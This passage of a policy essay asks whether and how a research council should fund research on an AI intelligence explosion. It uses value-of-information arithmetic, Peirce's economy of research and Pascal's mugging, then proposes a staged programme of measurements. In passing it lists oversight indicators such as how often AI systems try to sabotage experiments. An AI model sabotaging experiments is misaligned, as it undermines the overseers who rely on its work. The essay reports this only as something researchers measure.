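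Success is also hard to define, because research can be valuable even if the hypothesis behind it proves false. The asteroid survey succeeded by finding no large object on course for the Earth. A list of hypotheses that later proved correct would leave out that survey, along with every study that saved money by showing that a promising idea was wrong.

A research council could get a fairer sample from its own archives. It could take every proposal of a certain kind from, say, 1995 to 2005, which would have to include the rejected ones, and classify them by the evidence available at the time before finding out what happened to each. Some rejected applicants found money elsewhere, as the searchers for signals did, but most probably gave up, and even a complete archive couldn't show what their studies would have found.

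## Setting the evidence that a grant requires

The cold fusion panel disbelieved the claim but still favoured a few modest experiments to test it. This was consistent because believing a claim requires more evidence than testing it does. A research council that wants a rule for funding research on the intelligence explosion must first decide what the evidence must justify.

### Accepting, acting and pursuing

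Laudan, who wanted philosophers to stop arguing about demarcation, also distinguished several attitudes that scientists take to a theory. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) builds on two of them, acceptance and pursuit. Accepting a theory means treating it as true, which requires evidence that it probably is. Pursuing a theory means working on it, for example by stating it more exactly, drawing out its consequences and testing them, and a scientist can do this without believing the theory.

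Whitt (2023) reports in *Theory Pursuit* that for most of the nineteenth century, many chemists used John Dalton's atomic theory in their research but declined to accept it. If funders had required chemists to accept the theory first, these chemists could not have done the work that might have justified accepting it.

Duerr and Fischer note that people deciding what to pursue can rely on analogies and rules of thumb that would be far too weak to justify belief. People making these decisions can also back two rival theories at once. But they have to weigh what they could learn from a project against its cost and against other projects. With the best projects, they learn something whatever the result. Physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether or not it revealed the Higgs boson.

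Acting on a hypothesis requires yet another amount of evidence. A family insures its house against fire without accepting that the house will burn down. How probable a fire must be to justify buying the insurance depends on the price of the insurance and the value of the house.

Sumpter's word "nonsense" blurs these distinctions. In 2013 there was too little evidence to accept that an intelligence explosion was coming, and Häggström did not accept it either. Whether there was enough to justify a grant is a separate question.

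### Peirce's economy of research

In 1879, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce worked out a way to choose between research projects in his "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research". One of his examples was how to divide the time in a pendulum experiment between swings with the heavy end up and swings with it down. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, suggests that nobody in economics had done modern scientific research before Peirce's note.

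Peirce wanted to get the most valuable addition to knowledge from a given amount of money, time and energy. He reasoned that knowledge saves wasted effort, since people who are unsure of a quantity have to do more than necessary to be safe. He also knew that accuracy becomes more and more expensive. To halve the error of an average, an observer needs four times as many independent measurements. From this he derived the "urgency" of a study, meaning the benefit of the next small improvement divided by its cost:

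urgency = (h ÷ k) × e⁴ ÷ √(a + e²)

Here e is the present error, h reflects the value of the answer, k is the specific cost of the investigation, and a is a constant. Doubling h or halving k doubles the urgency, while doubling e multiplies it by 8 to 16. Urgency therefore depends much more on how little people know about a question than on the value of the answer or the cost of the study.

Peirce's rule was to start with the most urgent study, continue until it is no more urgent than another, and then carry on with both. He recalled that the chemist William Wollaston had made great discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea-tray, and that a thousand well-equipped chemists could no longer match them. Many years later he still thought that established work should continue while the trained people and instruments were there, but that new money should mainly go to opening up new fields.

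The formula assumes that each measurement reduces the error at a known rate. If that were true of research on the intelligence explosion, the huge errors there would favor funding it. But if nobody knows what to measure, k has no upper limit, and even complete ignorance does not make a study urgent. Peirce allowed for such cases in *§23. Economy of Research*, where he wrote that it may not be worth getting any information at all on a given subject.

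He also warned against precision in the wrong place. In *§14. The Evaluation of Exactitude*, he describes a survey of a two-part route in San Francisco. The surveyor took a driver's guess for one part and measured the other with extreme precision at great expense. A council would repeat this mistake if it paid to estimate r, the returns to research, to a second decimal place while nobody knew whether AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

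### What a study is worth

Peirce's formula suits quantities. When a choice depends on whether something will happen, analysts can instead calculate the value of information, the expected gain from deciding after a study rather than before it. *Decision frameworks for restoration & adaptation investment* traces the method to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 work at Harvard.

Suppose a government could spend $10 billion to prepare for an intelligence explosion. If an explosion comes, an unprepared country loses $200 billion, while a prepared one loses only the $10 billion it spent. The government puts the probability of an explosion at 2 percent. These figures are invented, and the sums below are in billions of dollars.

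1. Without a study, doing nothing costs 200 × 0.02 on average, or 4. Preparing costs 10. The government should do nothing.
2. With perfect knowledge, it would prepare only when an explosion was coming, at an average cost of 10 × 0.02, or 0.2. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 4 − 0.2, or 3.8, and no study can be worth more than that.
3. A real study makes mistakes. Suppose it gives an alarm in 80 percent of the cases where an explosion is coming and in 10 percent of the cases where none is. The overall chance of an alarm is 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1, or 0.114.
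4. After an alarm, the probability of an explosion is 0.016 ÷ 0.114, or 14 percent. Preparing pays whenever the probability is above 10 ÷ 200, or 5 percent, so the government prepares. After an all-clear the probability is 0.45 percent, and it does not.
5. Preparing after alarms costs 10 × 0.114 on average, or 1.14. The explosions that the study misses cost 200 × 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.8. The total is 1.94 instead of 4, so the study is worth about 2.1.

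About six out of seven alarms would be false, so even after an alarm the probability that an explosion was coming would be only 14 percent. That is too low to give anyone good reason to accept that one was coming, but the study would still be worth having.

The same calculation for other prior probabilities gives the following values, again in billions of dollars.

| Prior probability | Best choice without a study | Value of perfect knowledge | Value of this study |
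|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Do nothing | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.65% | Do nothing | 1.2 | 0 |
| 1% | Do nothing | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 2% | Do nothing | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 5% | Either | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| 10% | Prepare | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| 20% | Prepare | 8.0 | 0 |
| 50% | Prepare | 5.0 | 0 |

Below a prior of about 0.65 percent, the study is worth nothing, because even an alarm would leave the probability under 5 percent and the government would still do nothing. Perfect knowledge is worth most at a prior of 5 percent, where the arguments for and against preparing balance. In this example, the hypothesis needs a probability of about 0.65 percent to justify the study, 5 percent to justify preparing, and far more to be accepted.

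Acting on a hypothesis sometimes requires no more evidence than pursuing it. If preparing cost only $100 million, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.05 percent. A government with a prior of 2 percent should then prepare without funding this study, because neither result would change its decision.

The value of a study is also the most that anyone should pay for it. *The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention*, for example, concludes that society should spend no more than £39 per person on further evidence about a health programme for new students in Britain.

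The limit can be zero even for a useful treatment. *Using value of information methods to determine the optimal sample size* examines a possible trial of a treatment for heavy drinking among people with HIV in East Africa. If clinics used the treatment for 20 years, perfect knowledge of its effects could be worth $14.8 million. If they used it for only five or ten years, that knowledge would be worth nothing at the prices considered reasonable for the region, and the trial would not be worth running. Measurements of AI research may stay useful for even less time, because AI systems change quickly.

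The $2.1 billion figure also depends on the government acting on the result. If the chance of that is only one in ten, the study is worth about $210 million, and if the result comes too late for anyone to prepare, the study is worth nothing.

### When a study cannot tell the difference

Now suppose the study gives an alarm 80 percent of the time whether or not an explosion is coming. The probability of an explosion is still 2 percent after either an alarm or an all-clear. The government will do whatever it would have done without the study, so the study is worthless. Higher stakes do not change this, because the government does nothing after either result if the possible loss is $200 billion, and prepares after either result if it is $20 trillion.

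Sumpter's most serious objection was of this kind, since he had many plausible models and no data to choose between them. A study cannot help researchers choose between models if every model fits every possible result. If he was right about 2013, no grant to test the hypothesis would have been justified, even with the future of humanity at stake, until someone identified an observation for which the models made different predictions.

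The lower the prior probability of an intelligence explosion, the better a study must discriminate. With the costs in the example, an alarm changes the decision only if it raises the probability above 5 percent. From a prior of 2 percent, the alarm must be at least 2.6 times as likely if an explosion is coming as if one is not. From a prior of 0.1 percent, it must be about 53 times as likely, and from one in a million, about 53,000 times. Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence becomes usable once someone supplies figures like these.

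Before starting, an applicant should write down the possible results, how probable each would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false, and what decision each would change. A project to count the lines of code that AI systems write would probably not meet this standard, because the count could rise whether or not the hypothesis is true. A project to check whether a company's algorithms improve faster than its growth in staff and chips can explain is more likely to meet it.

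It is hard to build strong evidence from many weak studies. If a positive result is 55 percent likely when the hypothesis is true and 50 percent likely when it is false, each positive result multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by 1.1. Starting from a prior of 2 percent, ten independent positive results would be just enough to change the government's decision. But even if the hypothesis is true, the chance that all ten would be positive is only about 1 in 400.

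Very high stakes can make a good study worthless. If the prior stays at 2 percent and the error rates don't change, the study's value rises with the possible loss until the loss reaches $500 billion, where the study is worth $6.9 billion, and then falls. Above about $2.2 trillion, the study is worth nothing, because the government should prepare even after an all-clear. Someone who believes that the future of humanity is at stake, as Häggström thought it might be, may therefore have a better argument for preparing at once than for funding this study. A study of which preparations work would still be useful.

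### Outcomes that are too certain

Sumpter's upper threshold would exclude studies with predictable results, such as putting Häggström's newborn child in nitric acid.

The worked study also has an upper threshold, at a prior of about 19 percent. Above that, the probability stays over 5 percent even after an all-clear, so the government prepares whatever the study finds. The study is therefore as little use to someone who puts the probability of an explosion at 50 percent as to someone who puts it at 0.1 percent.

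A better study would have a higher limit. If it missed 5 percent of true cases instead of 20 percent, it could change the decision up to a prior of about 49 percent. Sumpter's upper threshold therefore depends partly on the study, so a council cannot set one figure for all proposals.

A test can still be valuable when its result is nearly certain. If the government is 99.9 percent sure of an explosion, perfect knowledge is still worth $10 million, because it has a one in a thousand chance of saving the whole $10 billion. A cheap, reliable check would therefore be worth buying. The acid experiment has no such value, because no decision depends on its result.

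### The quarrel over ratios

Häggström called himself a great fan of climate research, but said it received at least 1,000 times as much funding as his own subject and argued against putting all the money into one field. Sumpter thought a factor of 1,000 was small, because he expected a model's probability to fall exponentially as the amount of missing data grows.

Missing data make each detailed model improbable without making the intelligence explosion improbable. If every missing piece of data halves a model's probability, ten missing pieces reduce it by a factor of 1,024, and twenty by a factor of about a million. This is reasonable for a single detailed model in which someone has guessed twenty quantities, but an explosion could occur under many models. If there are 1,000 equally plausible models, each has a probability of only 0.1 percent. If 300 of them predict an explosion, its probability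 is 30 percent.

Distributing money in proportion to probability would also be a mistake. In the worked example, the study is worth $6.7 billion if the hypothesis has a 5 percent probability, but nothing if it has a 50 percent probability. By Peirce's formula, a lack of data makes a study more urgent, provided someone knows how to collect the data.

Häggström's ratio compares total budgets, but a funder needs to know what the next grant would achieve. Climate research might deserve 1,000 times as much money if there are 1,000 times as many useful measurements to make. A high ratio is a reason to look for neglected opportunities, but it does not prove that any exist.

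The ratio also needs updating. Overland and Sovacool's *The misallocation of climate research funding* uses a database of research grants from 333 funders to estimate that, from 1990 to 2018, climate research received $40 billion in the natural and technical sciences and $4.6 billion in the social sciences and humanities. The total comes to about $1.5 billion a year, the same figure as in UArctic's *The landscape of climate research funding*.

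The nearest comparable figure for AI covers AI safety as a whole. The sums in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 list of funders, add up to about $554 million for 2025. About $400 million of that came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Climate research received roughly 2.8 times as much as AI safety. The funders on the list expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, which is more than the old yearly average for climate grants.

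These figures are only roughly comparable. The climate figures are older and cover only competitive grants, so they leave out much basic funding for institutes. Many of the AI figures are best guesses, some money may appear twice, and the list does not cover what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

Most of the AI safety money also goes to other things, such as preventing misuse. If 1 percent of it went to research on the intelligence explosion, climate research would still receive about 280 times as much. If the share were 0.28 percent, or about $1.5 million a year, the ratio would be 1,000. The bulletin does not give the share, so Häggström's factor could still be right for his subject. It no longer describes AI safety in general, and applicants who say their field is neglected should say which field they mean.

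### The precedent of climate information

Climate economists have estimated the value of information for an uncertain danger. Chris Hope of the University of Cambridge studied the transient climate response, which is how much the Earth warms by the time carbon dioxide has risen by 1 percent a year for 70 years. The traditional range was 1 to 2.8 °C. Cambridge Judge Business School's *The value of climate change research* (2015) reports his estimate that halving this range would be worth $10.3 trillion if governments could adjust emissions by 2020, and $9.7 trillion if they could do so by 2030.

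The lower of these sums is more than 200 times the total value of the climate grants that Overland and Sovacool counted over 29 years. Information can be worth this much because it affects very large decisions. In their study of better climate satellites, Cooke et al. (2015) point out that governments can cut emissions sooner if warming turns out to be fast, and avoid unnecessary expense if it turns out to be slow.

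Hope acknowledged that governments would gain the $10 trillion only if they chose the best emissions policy once they had the information, which is a generous assumption. The speed of learning matters too. *The value of knowledge accumulation on climate sensitivity uncertainty* finds that learning climate sensitivity at once has value from the beginning of the century, while the value of learning it gradually becomes apparent only in the second half.

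Hope's study is a precedent for the method, but its figure can't be applied to AI. His economic model estimated the damage from each level of warming and the cost of each emissions policy. Nobody has a comparable model for the damage from faster AI progress, and it is unclear which policies would reduce that damage. Delay also matters more for AI. Hope estimated that acting ten years later loses only about 6 percent of the value, whereas a study of the intelligence explosion that arrives ten years late might have no value.

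### Pascal's mugging

A large enough potential loss seems to justify spending on almost any danger. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name that Yudkowsky introduced in 2007. In Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back something far more valuable the next day. Pascal does not believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the promised reward until it outweighs Pascal's doubts. Pascal always maximises expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

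If someone values the future of humanity at a million trillion dollars, then spending $10 billion on preparations that would certainly save it is worthwhile at any probability of catastrophe above one in 100 million. Nobody can tell a danger with a probability of one in 50 million, which would justify the spending, from one with a probability of one in 50 billion, which would not. The calculation also does not produce a stable recommendation, because there are endless rival dangers, including the danger that the preparations themselves cause the catastrophe.

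Philosophers and funders have proposed several safeguards, and each has a cost.

- Ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested treating anything below one in 10,000 as zero, since a healthy man of 56 does not worry about dying within the day. But people can divide one danger into many small ones and then ignore them all.
- Limit how much any outcome can count. This stops the mugger, but the limit is arbitrary, and beyond it a worse catastrophe counts no more than a lesser one.
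- Lower the probability as the stakes rise. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that a claim to control the fate of a vast number of people should start with a correspondingly tiny probability, since hardly anyone can be in that position. Yudkowsky objected that ordinary evidence could then never overcome the penalty, even when the claim was true.
- Trust rough estimates less. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed combining each estimate with what similar projects usually achieve. Suppose grants typically return benefits of 1 per dollar, give or take 1, and an applicant claims 100, give or take 100. Weighting each figure by its reliability gives about 1.01. If the applicant's estimate were accurate to within 1, the result would be 50.5. This method works badly for fields in which a few projects, such as Keeling's, are worth far more than the rest.

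As a check, a research council could repeat the calculation with an ordinary large loss, such as the $200 billion in the example, and reject any grant that passes only when the loss is the whole future of humanity. Some worthwhile projects would be rejected, but the council would no longer depend on figures that nobody can verify.

The hypothesis is not obviously a case of Pascal's mugging. The forecasters that METR asked gave median probabilities of 8 and 20 percent for a threefold speed-up by 2029, which are high enough to take seriously even without astronomical stakes. A tiny probability is more likely to appear when estimating what a particular grant would achieve. Suppose an explosion has a probability of 10 percent, one in ten explosions would be disastrous, and a grant has one chance in 100,000 of preventing the disaster. The overall probability that the grant prevents a disaster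 is then one in 10 million. An applicant who reports only the 10 percent leaves out the part of the argument that most needs evidence.

### Money taken from proven aid

A grant also uses money that could have been spent on something else. Thorstad told Into AI Safety that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each dollar, had shifted hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, towards AI safety. Some of that money had been going to programmes that save lives for about $5,000 each. He argued that people who take money from such well-tested programmes have a high bar to meet.

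The host answered that the sums were tiny compared with the AI industry's. By his count, AI safety received about $180 million in 2024, while private investors put $150 billion into AI. This does not answer Thorstad's objection, because the investors would not otherwise have spent their money on saving lives. A better reply is that the shift was only partial. The host found that Open Philanthropy still gave about $280 million to global health and wellbeing that year, roughly twice what it gave to AI safety.

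It is also hard to say how much of the shift was due to the intelligence explosion hypothesis. Thorstad writes that the hypothesis contributed, but he also discusses newer arguments about the dangers of AI that do not depend on an explosion.

The worked example shows how high his bar is. If the study costs $20 million, it returns $2.06 billion in expected benefits, or $103 for every dollar. But at $5,000 a life, the same $20 million would save 4,000 people. The study does more good only if a life is worth less than $515,000, well below the several million dollars that rich countries often use when they set safety rules.

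If the study cost $1 million, the same money would instead save 200 people. The study would be the better choice unless a life was worth more than $10.3 million. But if the government had only a one in ten chance of acting on the result, that threshold would fall to about $1 million. A cheap measurement that officials have promised to use might therefore meet Thorstad's standard, while an expensive research institute with no particular audience probably would not.

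Unlike a private donor, a research council usually cannot spend its budget on malaria nets. If it rejects a proposal, the money goes to other research. By Peirce's rule, the proposal has to beat the best of those alternatives. That alternative will rarely be as good as saving a life for $5,000, so a study can deserve a council's money even if a donor should spend theirs elsewhere.

Thorstad also argues for keeping the money, at least if the danger is distant. Safety methods designed for the rule-based AI programs of earlier decades may be largely irrelevant to today's learning systems, and today's methods may be just as irrelevant to whatever comes next. Later generations will also know more and may be richer. These are good reasons not to spend much now on detailed preparations for 2100. They apply less to measurements of how AI research works today, because nobody can make those measurements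 later.

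## Choosing what to fund and when to stop

Several bodies have already decided whether to support work related to the intelligence explosion. A research council could copy some of what they did, but would have to add to their approach.

### Earlier decisions

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, convened a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of AI. The association asked them to address public anxieties and consider whether research guidelines would be useful. They modelled their meeting at Asilomar in California on a 1975 meeting about the risks of recombinant DNA.

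*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. But its members still saw value in research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex AI systems. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better, distinguish its variants, and estimate how likely each was. Like the cold fusion panel, they favoured some research on a claim they doubted.

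The panel also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. One reader complained that he could find no published argument for this view.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency. By then many AI researchers had changed their attitude, mainly because machine perception had started to work. That was a good reason to expect capable AI sooner, but it was hardly evidence that progress would accelerate once AI did the research. Horvitz has since coauthored Chan and colleagues' 2026 paper, which calls for urgent preparation.

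In 2012, GiveWell considered whether to recommend the Singularity Institute, the small non-profit where Yudkowsky worked, and Karnofsky decided against it. He found its arguments unconvincing, saw few endorsements from people with strong records in relevant fields, and thought the institute avoided work that would give it clear feedback. He also rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of saving humanity would justify a donation.

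The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, asked its technical advisers and outside academics to review some of MIRI's papers. Open Philanthropy had strong reservations after the review and judged that MIRI had made limited progress. It gave MIRI $500,000 anyway, partly because it was unsure of its own assessment and wanted more variety in the field. A year later, after a respected machine learning researcher praised one of MIRI's papers, Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million over three years.

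Those papers were mostly mathematical theory about how to make very capable AI systems reliable, so reviewers could not learn from them whether AI progress would accelerate. A council could still copy the funder's approach by making a small first grant, consulting outside reviewers and giving more after a good result. But one favourable opinion is a weak reason to multiply a yearly budget by two and a half. A council that funds measurements can say in advance which results would justify more money.

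### Who pays for the work now

A few non-profit organisations support much of the current research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* has nine authors, all affiliated with the Elasticity Institute. Cunningham and colleagues thank METR for money and administrative help, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, for hosting them. They plan surveys and field experiments inside AI companies.

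Another group works at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen indicators of how far AI has taken over AI research and of its effects. Two of the paper's five authors did the work as GovAI fellows. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran an expert workshop on the same subject. The AI companies also pay for measurements of their own work and publish some of them.

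Governments mostly support work related to measuring the automation of AI research, rather than the measurement itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helps check companies' results on standard tests. But in September 2026, Chan and colleagues were still asking governments to fund independent capacity to measure this automation.

The field is small and closely connected. The Elasticity paper has two METR employees among its authors, and METR also supported the paper and ran one of the productivity surveys it uses. If a council paid a separate group to repeat the work, that independent check would be worth more than the size of the grant suggests.

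### What companies could publish

The cheapest useful data are already in company accounts. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how the companies divide their research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

Total research spending would help too, if companies also reported how the prices they pay had changed. If a company's research spending triples in a year while the average price of what it buys falls by a third, its research input grows 4.5-fold. Someone who used the spending figure alone would underestimate this growth and so overestimate r, the returns to research.

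The share of spending that goes on running AI researchers could be especially informative. In the older of the paper's two calibrations, the feedback loop sustains itself only once this share reaches about half, so a published figure of 5 percent would be strong evidence against an acceleration already being under way. Even 60 percent would not prove that there was an acceleration, because a company can spend money on running AI researchers that achieve little.

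Some of the fourteen indicators are similarly cheap to measure. One is the capital share, meaning compute as a percentage of all research spending, which a company could calculate from its accounts. The share should rise as machines replace people, but it also changes with the price of compute. If a company spends $2 billion on compute and $1 billion on the rest of its research, its capital share is 67 percent. If the price of compute then halves and nothing else changes, the share falls to 50 percent, even though AI does as much of the work as before.

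*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends reading the indicators together. About half of them bear on whether AI speeds up AI research, including compute efficiency, how researchers spend their time, and how companies divide their compute. The others mainly concern human oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments. Those matter for safety, but a council should not count them as tests of the hypothesis.

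Surveys are also cheap. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The table shows how much research input would grow if the number of researchers grew and nothing else did. It uses the same assumption as the earlier estimates, that labour starts with a third of the weight.

| Researchers, with compute fixed | Labour fully replaces compute | Intermediate case | Every idea needs a fixed amount of compute |
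|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | No change |
| 8 times as many | 3.3 times | 2 times | No change |
| 64 times as many | 22 times | 4 times | No change |

Asking managers about doubling the staff can show whether compute is an absolute limit. But the other two cases predict gains of 33 and 26 percent, and no manager can guess accurately enough to tell them apart. The predictions differ clearly at 64 times the staff, but no manager has experience of that.

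Transcripts offer another cheap check. METR reported in February 2026 that Amy Deng had used 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff working with Claude Code to look for an upper limit on the productivity gain. Researchers have also given AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents managed the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Tests like this show which parts of research AI can do, but not how much faster research as a whole would go.

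### What experiments could decide

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and existing data. They argue that experiments are now the best way to make progress, though they don't expect experiments to settle the question.

Their proposal that would best distinguish between the competing predictions is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and count the improvements they find. Companies normally give more compute to better researchers or more promising projects, so an ordinary comparison would mix the effect of compute with the effects of talent and project quality. Random allocation avoids this problem. A team that receives an eighth of the usual compute has eight times as many researchers per chip, so the experiment can test the predictions in the table without hiring anyone.

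The number of teams the experiment needs depends on how much teams with the same budget differ in what they achieve. Suppose they typically differ by a factor of two, and the experimenters want an 80 percent chance of telling the first two columns apart, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive. They then need about 29 teams at each budget if the ratio of researchers to chips is eight times today's, and about three if it is 64 times today's. Three would be too few in practice, but a few extreme budgets would be far more informative than many moderate ones.

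Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers could save money by using AI instead of human labour. That might even make the experiment a better test, because the hypothesis is about what happens when AI does the research. But today's agents may waste compute that later ones would use well, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with new systems.

Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better data. One way to find out would be to train four small models, one for each combination of old or new algorithms with old or new data. Suppose that, compared with the model that uses the old algorithms and old data, the new algorithms alone halve the compute needed to reach a given score, the new data alone cuts it to a quarter, and both together cut it to an eighth. Data would then account for two of the three doublings in efficiency.

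Ho and Whitfill say that such a result could lead them to consider an intelligence explosion less likely. But that depends on where the data come from. Cunningham and colleagues describe better filtering of text as a one-off gain, while AI systems might help to build the exercises that models learn from after their first training. The experimenters would have to separate the effects of these two sources, or both sides could cite the result as support.

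The remaining proposal is to check whether improvements found in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could make progress with small experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* cites Gundlach and colleagues, who compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Someone who measured only the smaller runs would have underestimated the improvement in the larger ones by a factor of about four.

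In a good test, researchers would have to predict the result of a larger run before anyone carries it out. But a run of 10^27 operations is more than 30 billion times the size of the larger of those two. A university could test a few steps within that range but would have to extrapolate across the rest.

One reader of Ho and Whitfill's proposal doubted that it would produce much that machine learning researchers didn't already know. He would rather study what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its need for many examples or its difficulty in learning on the job. That would help show when full automation might arrive, but not what happens to the pace of progress afterwards, so a council would need both kinds of study.

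A rough ranking of the options, from cheap to expensive, is as follows.

| Study | Cost | Power to discriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys of productivity | Very low | Weak, because people judge their own gains badly |
| Capital share of research spending | Very low | Weak, because prices also change it |
| Share of spending on running AI researchers | Very low, if companies agree | Strong if the share is small, weak if it is large |
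| Software efficiency of recent models | Low to moderate | Moderate, because r also depends on research input |
| Exchanging old and new data and algorithms | Moderate | Moderate, if it separates kinds of data |
| Small and medium scaling tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| Random compute budgets for AI agents | Moderate | Strong for present agents |
| Random compute budgets for human teams | High | Strong for present research |
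| Scaling tests at the size of leading models | Very high | Strong |

### A staged programme

A council could fund the cheap studies first, and the expensive ones only if the early results justified them. The sums and thresholds below are illustrations, and the council should set its own before it sees any results.

1. Six months and $1 million. Supporters and sceptics agree on one version of the hypothesis and write down what they expect each study to show. Researchers survey managers, estimate the software efficiency of recent models, and ask companies for their spending shares. They also simulate the compute experiment to check that it could tell the rival models apart.
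2. One year and $5 million. Two independent groups give random compute budgets to AI agents. Others run the data experiment and the smaller scaling tests.
3. Two years and up to $30 million. Human teams repeat the compute experiment, and at least one company lets outsiders test predictions on a large training run.

The compute experiment could provide the main rule for deciding whether to continue funding. Suppose eight times as many researchers per chip produce four times the research input. Three doublings of labour would then produce two doublings of input, so with a fixed stock of chips the loop accelerates if r is above 1.5. That threshold falls within Ho and Whitfill's central estimates from papers, which run from 1.2 to 1.9. If both groups found at least a fourfold gain in research input, the council should pay for the last stage.

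If the gain were only twofold, r would have to exceed 3. The council could stop funding tests of a software-driven explosion if the upper ends of both groups' margins of error were below a threefold gain, at which r would have to be about 1.9. It should first check the more extreme budgets, because if labour can fully replace compute, each further doubling of labour brings a larger gain. These results would not rule out an explosion that also involved faster hardware development.

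Results between these limits would justify one larger repetition, with a new margin of error agreed beforehand. If that also failed to distinguish between the models, the council should stop funding the work. It should also stop after the first six months if no company supplies data and the simulations show that the experiments would be uninformative.

The council also needs a final date. METR's notes include a simple model by Thomas Kwa that predicts 99 percent automation of AI research in about 2032. That forecast is uncertain, but a programme with its first results due in 2033 would run a large risk of finishing too late.

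A few cheap figures, such as software efficiency and the division of spending, are worth collecting for years after the programme ends, because r can change. The council should say which change would reopen the larger programme. For example, the programme could restart if two successive models each raised measured research productivity by more than 15 percent per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the threshold in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues.

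It should choose no more than two or three such signals. If each of the fourteen indicators had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in any quarter, and their errors were independent, there would be at least one false alarm in 51 percent of quarters. Someone who chose the indicator afterwards could then find apparent support for an acceleration about twice a year.

### How the programme could go wrong

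The companies that own the most important data have an interest in how people interpret it. A company might exaggerate automation to attract customers and investors or, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns, understate it to avoid government intervention. Selective reporting can mislead even if every published number is true. If five companies improved their software efficiency by factors of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and only the best two published their results, readers would see an average of 4.5 instead of 3.2.

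A council should be suspicious when a company changes a definition, stops publishing a data series after a bad year, or shows outsiders only a summary. In 2024, many leading companies stopped disclosing how much compute they used for their models' initial training. Companies could protect some commercial secrets by reporting confidentially to an independent body that combines their figures into industry totals. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making reporting compulsory, because existing laws either cover the internal use of AI poorly or do not specify which indicators companies must report. A research council can't compel companies to report, so it should make access to data a condition of any grant that depends on that data.

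Few researchers can afford tests at the scale of the leading models, so they may be tempted to study small models and draw conclusions about large ones. Reviewers can recognise this problem when an applicant extrapolates far beyond the largest run in the proposal, or never predicts a result that someone else could check. If no company will host a large test, researchers may have to limit their conclusions to small systems.

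Results may also arrive too late to be useful. Companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, so outside researchers start late. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every three months, it will grow 64-fold during an 18-month study. A team is falling behind if the systems it tests are off the market before it publishes, or if it has no plan to repeat the work on newer systems.

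*Measuring AI R&D Automation* acknowledges that many of its indicators record automation that has already happened, and that a small change in them may accompany a much larger change in the speed of research. If AI does 95 percent of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research can go 20 times as fast. At 99 percent it can go 100 times as fast, so a four-point rise in the indicator can mean a fivefold rise in possible speed.

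Supporters may change the hypothesis after a null result, for example by saying they had always meant hardware as well. Sceptics can also change their definition of real research to exclude the AI's work after a positive result. CSET warns that new data may not settle the dispute, because people who disagree start from different assumptions about how AI research works, but it still thinks better indicators would be valuable.

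Written predictions help with funding decisions because they show which assumptions lead to different results. If someone's prediction fails and their confidence doesn't change, the council has less reason to fund their next prediction.

Finally, research can turn into advocacy. Chan and colleagues review evidence that they call preliminary and sometimes mixed, and in the same paper urge governments to find ways to constrain an intelligence explosion. Several of them work for AI companies that such policies would affect. The AAAI panel came close to the opposite kind of advocacy when it suggested reassuring the public. Scientists may give advice, but readers have to be able to tell which recommendations depend on the measurements.

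The council could ask applicants what they would recommend if r turned out to be 0.5, and what they would recommend if it were 1.5. If the answers are the same, their policy may still be sensible, but the study isn't needed to support it. Other warning signs are a publicity campaign that begins before the results are in and a budget that spends more on communication than on measurement. The council could fund policy work through a separate grant with different reviewers, and require the researchers to publish their data and null results whether or not these help their cause.
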